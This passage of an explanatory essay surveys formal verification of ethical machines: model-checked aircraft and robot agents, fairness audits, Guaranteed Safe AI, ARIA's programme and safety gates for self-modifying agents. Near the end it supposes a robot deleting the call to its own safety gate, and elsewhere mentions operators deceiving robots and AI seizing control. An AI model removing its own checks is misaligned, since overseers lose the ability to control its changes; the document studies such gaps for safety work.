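The team ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an unknown aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one. The rules require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three more plans. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a mid-air collision (rank 4). An emergency landing also risks that collision, and it takes the aircraft below 500 feet, where the aircraft may hit something on the ground. The agent turns left, and when the intruder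 matches the turn, the agent heads back to base.

The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so it explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues verified that if the chosen plan violates that concern, every plan not yet tried violates the same concern or one at least as serious. Each search covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

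These four properties are weaker than the claim that the agent always picks the best plan. Both the emergency landing and the return to base risk a collision in the air, so an agent that wrongly preferred the emergency landing would still satisfy all four. The team noted that further properties of the same kind can establish the full claim. The 2016 article states as a result that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one of the checks behind this result, in which the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and the possible sites now include an empty field where it would violate nothing. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a road only if there is no empty field.

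The theorem covers how the agent chooses among the available plans, using the ranking it has been given. An inconsistency in the 2013 paper shows how much depends on that ranking. In a third scenario, the brakes fail as the unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry on into a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as gravest, at 4, and damage to the unmanned aircraft as mildest, at 1, but the program listing on a later page reverses the four ranks. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, an agent using the ranks in the listing would drive straight into the manned aircraft. The listing is probably a misprint, because the agent in the paper turns left. But model checking would correctly confirm for either version that the agent picks the least unethical plan according to its ranking.

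### Two people and a hole

The aircraft's planner supplies the likely violations along with each plan, but a machine can also predict violations itself by simulating each action before choosing one. Alan Winfield and colleagues built such a "consequence engine" for small robots called e-pucks. One e-puck headed for a target while others, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The proposed scores were 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole, so the robot could block a "human" to keep it out of the hole. With one "human", the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

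In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker can search. This version goes through the parties in order of priority, humans first and then the robot. For each party, it adds up the scores of each action's predicted outcomes and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. The robot then picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its target.

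The team first placed the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had an even chance of stepping towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because they sometimes do. But the team could prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in.

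A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed how much the condition leaves out. The first human never fell into the hole, but the second had a 71.875 percent probability of falling in. The robot cannot tell that anyone is in danger until the humans start moving. By then it has made its first move, always to the far corner, and the hole lies between it and the second human. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a move that leaves only bad options.

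The team also verified the engine without placing it in a world. The checker gave it four abstract actions to choose from. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes (the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot has a collision), which makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that every alternative will do the same, put a human in the hole, or cause a human to collide with something.

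The engine never picks a worse option than it has to, yet a human falls into the hole in almost three out of four simulated runs. Both results are correct, but a hospital that had only the first could easily mistake it for a guarantee about patients. The percentage comes from a very crude simulation and would be different for a real robot, as the e-puck trials suggest. Even so, a proof that a machine chooses well among its options doesn't guarantee that it will have a good one, and its own earlier choices may leave it with none.

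### A robot that steps in the way

The e-pucks' Python controller mixed ethical decisions with everything else, which made it hard to derive an accurate model from it. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues addressed this problem in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote a Python library for BDI agents and a translator that automatically turns such an agent into a model. They used the library to control a humanoid robot, with Asimov's three laws as a test ethical code. They chose the laws for being well known and simple, and did not recommend them.

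The ethical part of the controller sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the limbs. It simulates each proposed task. If all of them would let a human get too close to danger, it generates three more, each of which sends the robot to a different point on the human's path. It then compares the tasks in pairs, in this order:

1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
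2. If they are level, which brings the robot closer to where a human has told it to go?
3. If they are still level, which keeps the robot itself further from danger?

A final rule breaks ties by walking distance or waiting time. Each of the three comparisons has a threshold, so two tasks tie if both meet it. The thresholds are therefore part of the ethics. For example, a high threshold for its own safety would make the robot more inclined to protect itself.

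The physical trials took place in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one "dangerous" object and one safe one. A second humanoid robot played the human and walked at about two centimetres a second, half the speed of the ethical robot. Left to itself, the ethical robot avoided the dangerous object, but it went there when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the ethical robot stepped in front of it and stopped it. If the ethical robot had orders to go elsewhere, it carried them out afterwards. Each published result is a single run that the team considered representative.

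For the verification, the checker ignored the arena and supplied every possible result of the comparisons. Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each law:

- If the robot chooses a task, the alternative is not safer for the human.
- If the alternative follows the human's order better, the chosen task is safer for the human.
- If the alternative is safer for the robot, the chosen task is better for the human's safety or follows the order better.

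With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute.

The team also tried to prove that the robot always chooses some task, but the proof quickly failed with a counterexample. The checker could supply circular comparisons, in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No task is then best, so no rule applies and the robot selects nothing. Real distances cannot produce such a circle, so the team restricted the checker to consistent comparisons, and the proof succeeded. The theorem now depends on the assumption that comparisons are consistent, for which the team gave an informal argument.

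The formulas also need proofreading. In the paper's notation, task1 ≺ task2 means that task1 is preferable. The formula printed for the first law requires that the chosen task is *not* preferable to the alternative for the human's safety, which is the opposite of the English explanation. This must be a misprint, since the checker would have rejected it. But other mistakes can pass the checker. In the formula printed for the third law, the human's safety and the robot's safety are swapped. It begins "if the robot chooses task1 and task2 is safer for the human", which never happens, so the formula is true whatever the robot does about its own safety.

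### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two kinds. The first concerns whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as in the proofs about Asimov's laws. The second concerns whether the theory and its settings give the right answer in a particular situation. Dennis and Fisher concluded from the case of a smart home that the second kind is needed even if everyone affected has inspected and approved the values and priorities, though some people argue that such approval makes it unnecessary.

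The home could turn on the lights and try to evacuate its occupants. It followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because electricity costs money. They tried to verify that the home always chooses to evacuate its occupants if there is a fire, day or night.

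At night, the doctrine forbids the evacuation. People can't see to leave unless the lights are on, so the lights are a means of reaching safety. They also have a negative value, which makes them a harmful means. The doctrine bans harmful means as a separate condition from the overall balance, so the evacuation is forbidden even though its benefit is ten times the harm.

Each line of this model looks sensible, and many people would have approved it. The designers missed the problem at first, and then could not initially agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which makes the harm a side effect rather than a means. A proof that the program applies double effect correctly would have succeeded on the faulty version. The designers found the fault because they also asked what people would want the house to do in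 a fire.

### Fairness in recorded decisions

All the machines discussed so far have rules that a checker can run. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) applied formal methods to two systems without examining their internal workings. One was COMPAS, which courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other decides on loans. Their logic combines O ("obligatory") and P ("permitted") with □ and ◇, so it can distinguish a system that is always fair from one that is fair only at times. They wrote five properties for each system and compared them with public datasets of past decisions using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

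COMPAS failed three of the five requirements: assessing people without using sensitive attributes, not labelling anyone a likely reoffender because of those attributes, and not labelling anyone without prior offences a likely reoffender. The loan system failed two: treating similar applicants alike, and not basing decisions on sensitive attributes. The authors concluded that neither system is ethical.

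The formulas do not support this conclusion well. The paper writes the ban on labelling people because of race as ¬P(η → σ), where η means "this person is African-American" and σ means "COMPAS gives this person a score of 5 or more". In this logic, ¬P(X) means O(¬X), and η → σ is false only when η is true and σ is false. The formula therefore means O(η ∧ ¬σ), which requires everyone to be African-American and have a score below 5. Any realistic dataset violates that, however fair the system is. The matching formula for loans requires every applicant to be a woman whom the bank turns down.

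Some of the successes are equally empty. The duty to give every loan applicant a decision becomes O(δ ∨ ¬δ), "it ought to be that the system approves the loan or does not", which no system could violate. The right to appeal against a rejection also holds automatically, because the datasets have no record of appeals and the rejection itself stands for permission to appeal. The general axioms have a similar problem. One makes any system with an added explanation tool ethical, and another makes every ethical system fair at all times. Together they imply that attaching an explanation tool to a biased system makes it permanently fair.

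One of the failed properties requires the same decision for any two loan applicants with similar credit scores and incomes, so a single such pair in the data with different decisions is enough to refute it. The paper presents this failure as a sign of gender discrimination, but the formula does not mention gender, and two men with similar scores and incomes but different decisions would also violate it.

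Priya T.V. and Rao examined recorded decisions, not the models' weights or training, and they make no claim about the systems as deployed. Checking a dataset is a form of testing. It can prove that a system has broken a rule, which is useful when nobody can inspect the system, but a clean record would not prove that the system will follow the rule in its next decision.

### What a proof costs

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, describes the choice between symbolic and learned systems as a compromise. Symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. Verification scales badly even for symbolic systems, because each new option or input multiplies the number of possible states, a problem engineers call state explosion.

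For example, the humanoid robot's program makes three main comparisons for each pair of tasks, and each comparison has three possible results: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Two tasks form one pair, which gives 3^3 = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which give 3^9 = 19,683. When Bremner and colleagues let the checker supply any combination for three tasks, they stopped it after a week without a result. When they allowed only consistent comparisons, it finished, but the model had 1,708,076 states and each of the three proofs took between 64 and 77 hours. In the trial where it saved the "human", the robot compared five tasks: two objects to walk to and three points on the human's path. Five tasks form ten pairs, which give 3^30 combinations, or about 200 trillion, before excluding inconsistent ones. The published search therefore covered fewer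 tasks than the robot compared in its own trial.

Theorem proving avoids the explosion. The robot chooses a task that beats every other in the ordering, and one task can beat another only if it is at least as safe for the human, so no other task is safer than the chosen one. This short argument establishes the first law for any number of tasks. Mermet takes this general approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, deriving formal properties from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules and then proving that an agent's behaviour entails them. But the short argument covers only the ordering as written on paper. Someone still has to prove that the Python program computes that ordering, and proofs about real code have taken a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware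 and keeps other programs apart), which took 20 person-years to verify.

AI could reduce this effort by writing the proofs. A simple checker can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. The theorems would still have limits. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error might cover only inputs up to a set size.

Making proofs easy to produce would remove several weaknesses of verified ethical agents. Bremner and colleagues checked a model of their agent and recommended, for full assurance, a tool that works on the Python code itself. An AI that writes proofs could attempt to verify the code directly, and could prove the result for any number of tasks. Engineers could also produce a new proof after every change to the program, which matters a great deal if the program changes itself, and they could ask many more questions like the one about the fire.

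Someone still has to decide what to prove and state it correctly. This is easier for memory errors because one definition works for every program. Harm and fairness have no such shared definition, so each ethical machine needs its own. An AI could write both the specifications and the proofs, but a proof checker would accept a valid proof of a useless theorem such as O(δ ∨ ¬δ). If proofs become easy to produce, more of the work of verification will be reading the theorems. A reader checking Ana's robot would need to notice that the theorem covers only what the robot believes about her allergy. If her record is wrong, the robot can give her a drug she is allergic to without violating either property.

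## What the proof assumes about the world

Any program that makes decisions about people carries the same risk as Ana's robot. It can only test symbols in its own memory, so it can follow its code in every run, as its builders proved it would, and still hurt someone.

### The cart in the corridor

Suppose a hospital robot pushes a heavy linen cart between wards. Before each move, a separate piece of software looks at the robot's options and marks those that would harm a person. The robot then runs these lines:

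```
safe = all options without the mark "harms a person"
if safe is empty: stay where you are
else: make the most useful move in safe
```

The proof shows that the robot never makes a marked move, because only the last line of the program moves the robot, and that line picks from a list that contains no marked moves.

One night a patient collapses in the corridor under a blanket, and the camera software classifies the shape as a pile of laundry. Because the marking software does not mark moves that push laundry aside, the robot drives the cart into him, and the theorem is still true.

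For every move a, the engineers proved do(a) → ¬marked(a). The hospital wants do(a) → ¬harms(a). To derive that from the proof, it needs a further premise, harms(a) → marked(a), which means that the marking software is a sound checker that marks every harmful move. Nobody can establish this premise from the formulas alone, because "harms" refers to what happens to people in a corridor, not to anything in the program. And if the robot can rewrite the marking software, the mark may come to mean something else.

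Real designs have this structure too. The verified aircraft agent relies on its route planner for the marks, and Drechsler and Plump's program relies on whatever labels emotional pressure as manipulative.

In the case of the patient under the blanket, the error occurred in converting sensor data into symbols. Charisi and colleagues note that there are many ways to do this. The choice has moral consequences. If the camera software gives a 30 percent probability that the shape is a person, the robot's response depends on a threshold that the ethical code doesn't specify. If the robot stores "person ahead" only above 50 percent, it drives on. If the threshold is 20 percent, it stops, but it will also often stop for laundry.

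A forecast can fail even when the sensors work. For example, the camera might correctly detect a patient standing in the corridor, and the software might predict that he will step aside, as most people do. If he is deaf and facing the other way, he may not move.

The robot can also overlook a fact that matters. Suppose the corridor is empty and the software predicts the cart's path perfectly, but a wheel catches an oxygen tube that runs across the floor to a patient in a side room. Nobody programmed the software to treat tubes as important, so even with a better camera it would not have looked for one or worked out what would happen to it.

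Planning makes all these errors more dangerous because the robot searches for moves that are not marked as harmful. If the marking software misses 1 percent of harmful moves, independently of each other, and the robot considers 100 harmful moves that would get it to the ward on time, the chance that at least one is left unmarked is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If that move is the fastest, the robot takes it. A planner that considers more options finds more of these mistakes.

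### The frame problem

The oxygen tube is an instance of the frame problem. In AI, the name first referred to the difficulty of stating in logic everything an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers widened it to the question of how a reasoner can tell which of countless facts are relevant to its next action.

Briggs applied the frame problem to machine ethics in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, using a deliberately trivial ethical code. A robot is in a room with several towers of coloured soda cans. Its only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to somebody who is absent. A program can apply a single rule perfectly, so anything the robot does wrong must come from the information it applies the rule to.

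When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives through the tower's cans because nobody gave it the rule that driving into a tower destroys it. The programmer can add that rule, but it would not cover a red tower hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower toppling onto the red one. A robot that can also throw things or repaint towers needs still more rules. A malicious operator only has to find one consequence that is physically possible and that the robot cannot derive.

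Operators can also lie. Briggs imagines a robot that believes whatever people tell it, so it destroys the red tower when the operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. An improved version trusts its own sensors but believes a false claim that the owner has given the tower away. The next version stops believing anyone who gives an unethical order. This stops the liar, but the robot also disbelieves users who forgot which tower was whose and try to explain their mistake. Briggs concludes that the robot has to infer what its operator believes and intends, which is much harder than applying a rule about soda cans.

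Supplying every relevant rule causes the opposite problem, in which the robot spends too long reasoning to act. Briggs recalls a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in which one robot fails because it misses an obvious implication of its action. The next is too busy deriving irrelevant implications to act, and the third is too busy listing the implications it has decided to ignore. A robot that checked for every possible trick would stall in the same way. Briggs's example is a robotic weapon that works through millions of ways its operators might be misusing it while an enemy attacks.

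### The cost of moral calculation

Moral reasoning takes computing time even if the inputs are perfect, and the amount depends on the ethical theory. Suppose a nursing robot has 40 patients, too many for one shift, and knows how long each would take and how much each would benefit. If its ethical code requires it to serve patients in order of arrival, it goes through the list once. If its ethical code is utilitarian, it has to find the group of patients with the greatest total benefit that fits into the shift. There are 2^40 possible groups, about 1.1 trillion, and checking them all at a million per second would take almost 13 days.

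Cleverer methods can usually solve a case of this size quickly. But the general problem, known as the knapsack problem, is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every instance. The robot would also have to forecast the benefits, which may take far longer than the calculation itself.

Following rules does not always take less computation than utilitarianism. Checking "never make a marked move" only requires reading the mark, but "never cause a death" requires much the same forecasts as utilitarianism. Charisi and colleagues add that the more a formal language can express, the more computation it takes to work out what follows from a set of statements, or whether they are consistent. The difficulty comes from this expressiveness rather than from storing a great many facts. Symbolic systems need an expressive language because somebody has to write out all their common sense explicitly.

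A deadline weakens what a proof can guarantee. If the robot acts only on a finished proof, it still never does anything it has not proved permissible, but it neglects duties that it could not prove in time, so it meets the first of the two conditions from 2006 and fails the second. If it instead takes the best option found so far, the theorem "no available option is better" becomes "no option examined so far is better", which may be a very weak guarantee. The knapsack problem allows a compromise, because known algorithms quickly find a group whose benefit is provably within, say, 1 percent of the best. Few moral problems allow this. Even short delays can matter, since the prover took three seconds over one question in the 2021 gun simulation, and an attacker would have time to fire again.

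The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested letting a human operator override a robot's ethical component after entering credentials, so that investigators could later identify who had overridden it. Briggs notes that this would also help a robot that was stuck calculating. However, it would give the final decision to the operator, who lied in the soda-can room.

### Decisions and outcomes

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) argued that nobody can be certain that a general AI will have good effects. He distinguished what an agent intends, what it does and what happens as a result. A proof about a program covers only what happens up to the point where the program sends its output to the motors. To guarantee results, the designers would need a model of the world so that they could work backwards from acceptable outcomes to the motor commands that produce them.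 Physics allows only limited prediction even for three bodies moving under gravity, and models of human behaviour are far less successful. Jilk also applied Rice's theorem, a result about what automatic checkers can decide, but his argument about outcomes does not depend on it.

Jilk's main target was the layered design of machines like the verified aircraft, in which a small logical component makes the decisions and other software does the rest. He calls such a component an "agentic homunculus", an agent inside the agent, and imagines an extreme version that can output only G, for "choose a good action", or B, for "choose a bad one". The programmers make it output G every time and prove that it does. The machine's intentions are then provably good, but its actions depend entirely on the code that turns G into movement.

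Real layered designs verify much more than this, but in Jilk's view they stay manageable only by leaving out the hard part. Designers can include more of perception and physics in the verified component, which ties its decisions more closely to what happens but makes the proof harder.

He gives the example of a machine with the rule "never kill a human". Even if it always recognises humans, it needs a definition of killing. A list of methods, such as weapons and poisons, will never be complete, and a machine that gains from a death will find a method that is not on the list. The more abstract rule "do not be the cause of a human's death" needs no such list but leaves "cause" undefined. If someone dies because the machine was in another room helping somebody else, it is unclear whether the machine caused the death.

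Jilk accuses the designers of equating intentions with outcomes. That is unfair to Fisher, who has described the method as verifying what a system tries to do. But readers can easily make this mistake, because it is tempting to shorten the theorem to "the robot never harms anyone."

A guarantee that depends on assumptions is still useful. Suppose the linen cart never exceeds 1 metre per second, starts braking as soon as anybody comes within 3 metres, and takes at most one second to stop. Suppose also that people move at no more than 2 metres per second. While the cart brakes, it covers at most 1 metre and a person covers at most 2, so it cannot hit anyone before it has stopped. If it does, at least one assumption was false. Perhaps the sensors missed a person behind a door, the brakes were worn, or a child was running. Engineers can investigate each of these separately and need not look for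 a mistake in the braking rule.

Such a proof can remove only the risk that comes from the program itself. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40. Jilk accepts that verification can be useful in narrow, regulated domains and can raise confidence elsewhere, but he objects to calling the result certainty.

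### Guaranteed Safe AI

The modern version of the proposal makes the assumptions about the world part of the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least bound the probability of failure. As in *Provably safe systems*, nobody needs to understand the AI itself.

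For the linen cart, the world model would describe the corridors, the brakes and how people move. The specification might allow at most one collision in a million trips, and the verifier would have to prove from the model that the cart stays within that limit.

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For the world model, the lowest rank is having none, and the next is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Above those are models of cause and effect that human experts have audited, and then models that someone has proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The highest rank also uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The painkiller dispenser's limit of four doses belongs to the highest rank, since it holds however often people press the button.

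The paper suggests modelling human behaviour as a set of things a person might do, with no probabilities attached. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe whichever of them happens. The proof could no longer assume that the deaf patient will step out of the cart's way, because standing still would be in the set. This works by making the machine more cautious. If the set also includes throwing oneself under the wheels, the cart may never be allowed to move while anyone is near.

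The oxygen tube is a harder case. By the paper's definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much. A model that omits the tube would violate this definition, but the definition doesn't include a method for identifying relevant effects, so whoever builds the model still has to deal with the frame problem.

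The risk from errors in the model also grows over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. The proof does not supply ε, so people have to estimate it from evidence about the world, which requires some of the testing that proof was meant to replace.

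For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over that has fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions.

### Doubts about the models

Most of the criticism is about the models of the world, not the mathematics. In 2024, engineers pointed out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers have used formal verification in such machines, including for the computer that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but that proof covers the computer's design, not the landing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) approved of formal verification in general but complained that many papers "substantially over-claim".

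How much of the world a proof has to model depends on the exact claim, as DNA synthesis shows. Dalrymple and colleagues count a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and the proof needs no model of the human body. Proving that the machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to people. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an illness can take years to develop.

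Such a simulation would also need data about the body it starts from. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

Defenders of the approach reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary machines, because they can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, and they already have good formal models of materials, circuits and fluids. This helps more with dangers in the system itself than with damage that its normal behaviour does elsewhere. For example, a program could send a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database server and trigger an unknown bug. To exclude this, the proof would have to cover every system the program might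 reach. In that debate, one leading defender described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, for instance with software that provably never leaks its cryptographic keys.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models must be possible if AI is as dangerous as people fear. They reason that an AI able to seize control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. But such an AI would only need to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Many accidents, like the one with the cart, can also happen without anyone making an accurate prediction.

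Proponents of world models argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that these are at least written down in a world model. Hospital staff who read "nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second" can object that children run faster than that. They can't do this if the same belief is only implicit in the data used to train a neural network.

The defenders also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and they were right. But that doesn't make a proof any safer to rely on if its model of the world is wrong.

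### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the approach with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The plan in early 2024 was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

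The programme has since cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

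ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on AI that controls physical systems, though the first round will run to completion. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the priority is now cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware already in use, including code on millions of Android devices.

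Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a model of a computer can be far more accurate than a model of a hospital corridor. As a precedent, Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered only the software, so they did not guarantee a safe flight.

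ARIA still aims to apply verification to the physical world, and Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For fields where causes are uncertain, such as epidemiology and climate science, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong.

She also treats a problem that critics raised in 2024 as unsolved. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the machine in front of them. A hospital could check every line of a proof about the linen cart without learning whether the manufacturer had fitted different brakes from those in the proof.

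As AI agents write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore interested in tools that reveal hidden assumptions and in monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. Such a monitor might stop the linen cart when the supposed laundry starts to move, but it would probably miss the oxygen tube unless the model included tubes.

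## What a change to the code does to the proof

A proof about a program applies only to the version of the code it was written for. Once the dispenser has changed the 4 in its program to a 6, the old proof describes a program that is no longer running. Engineers can write a new proof from scratch after every edit, or they can prove once that no permitted edit makes the program unsafe.

Starting over is practical when new versions are rare. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the developers of an agent system required each new capability to pass automatic checks fixed in advance. They also repeated the original safety checks at six further releases, and the system passed every time. But a machine that rewrites itself while it works may go through thousands of versions before anyone looks at it, so it needs the general argument.

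### Safe at the start and after every change

The general argument is a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for every whole number by proving it for 0 and then proving that it carries over from each number to the next. Call the first version of the program P0, the version after one change P1, and so on. Every version meets the specification if two premises hold:

1. P0 meets the specification.
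2. If a version meets the specification and the gate accepts a change to it, the next version also meets the specification.

Ana's nursing robot has one rule for giving her the drug, which requires "prescribed" and "not allergic", and another for calling a nurse in every other case. Its specification forbids giving the drug unless the robot's beliefs meet both conditions. Suppose the gate reads the new rules after each proposed edit and accepts them only if every rule ending in "give the drug" requires both conditions.

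Suppose the robot proposes an extra rule, "if no nurse answers, call a doctor". The gate accepts it because the rule gives nobody a drug. Then the robot proposes "if Ana is in pain and no nurse answers, give the drug". The gate rejects this rule, even though it looks kind, because it would let the robot give the drug without a prescription. Premise 2 holds for this gate because the gate accepts only sets of rules in which every rule that gives the drug has both conditions.

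The gate is sound but incomplete. It would also reject "if a doctor at the bedside orders the drug and Ana is not allergic, give the drug", even in a hospital where such an order always counts as a prescription. Designers can improve on this gate, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate for arbitrary programs can accept every improvement and nothing else.

If engineers have proved the gate sound, small risks don't add up over a million changes. By induction, the millionth change is no more likely to break the specification than the first.

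The gate must check an update's safety separately from its usefulness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that update themselves, warns that success in one setting shows only that an update is useful, and does not authorise the agent to use it more widely. The rule that gives Ana the drug when no nurse answers might relieve her pain very well, but that would not show that the rule is safe.

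A third edit exposes a gap in the two premises. Suppose the robot deletes the line that calls the gate, to save time. Its rules about the drug haven't changed, so the new version meets the specification and the gate accepts it. Premise 2 has held so far, but nothing checks the next edit. The induction therefore needs a stronger claim, that each version meets the specification *and* changes itself only through a sound gate.

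How hard the proof is depends on how deep the changes go. The shallowest changes affect only the facts and rules the machine reasons from. Deeper changes rewrite the code that perceives and plans, but leave a fixed core alone. The deepest rewrite the core itself, meaning the ethical code, the logic or the gate. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly sorts self-modifying language-model agents by whether they change their prompts, their memories and skills, their weights or the code around the model.

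### New facts and new rules

Some changes to the rules are predictable enough for designers to list them all. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, did this for a smart home whose values depend on the situation. Each situation, or context, has a guard formula (a logical condition such as "it is night") and an update to the ethical code that applies while the guard is true.

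In their simplest example, the home looks at the lights every ten minutes. Having the lights off is always worth +1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. If a light is on, the home works out the total value of switching it off:

- By day, people can see anyway, so the total is 1 and the light goes off.
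- In the evening, the total is 1 − 10 = −9 and the light stays on.
- At night, the total is 1 + 0 = 1 and the light goes off.

In every cycle, the full system, JUNO, goes back to a default version of the code and applies the updates whose guards are true at that moment, so changes from earlier cycles, such as last night's values, do not carry over. Updates whose guards can be true together must not give different values to the same thing, so their order does not matter. With n contexts, there are at most 2^n versions of the code, or 32 for five contexts, and the designers could have written them all down in advance.

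A model checker can therefore search them all. Dennis and colleagues let it switch the guards on and off in every possible sequence, and proved

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

where D means that the agent attempts the action. In other words, whenever the home believes there is a fire, it sooner or later tries to evacuate the house. The proof succeeded for a utilitarian version of the home and for a Kantian one, which refuses to use people merely as a means. The two versions differ elsewhere. If noisy children are disturbing a parent, the utilitarian home switches on the games console to keep them quiet. The Kantian home does so only if the parent is wrapping Christmas presents, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television programme.

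Residents are expected to edit the contexts themselves. In one example, safety is worth 50 and being awake at night is worth −1. Suppose a light sleeper changes the −1 to −60. If an evacuation wakes everybody, it then scores 50 − 60 = −10 in a night-time fire, and a utilitarian home would leave the family in bed. The old proof does not cover the edited home, but a new search would fail and return "fire at night" as the counterexample, so the resident can see what the edit has done.

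This method needs a list of contexts, and an agent that learns new rules has no such list. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, concludes that proofs before deployment are useful but not sufficient for such agents, and that the agents should also check themselves while they run. Her method uses metarules, which are rules about the agent's other rules and actions. Whenever the agent is about to act, the program looks for two kinds of metarule:

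- solve(action) states conditions under which the action may go ahead.
- solve_not(action) states conditions that block it.

The agent acts only if at least one solve rule for the action succeeds and no solve_not rule does. The conditions in these rules can depend on the context and the agent's role. In a video game, almost any reaction to a criminal is acceptable unless small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout or call the police, while a police officer may also make an arrest. The agent can learn any number of new rules for reacting to criminals, because each reaction must still satisfy the metarules.

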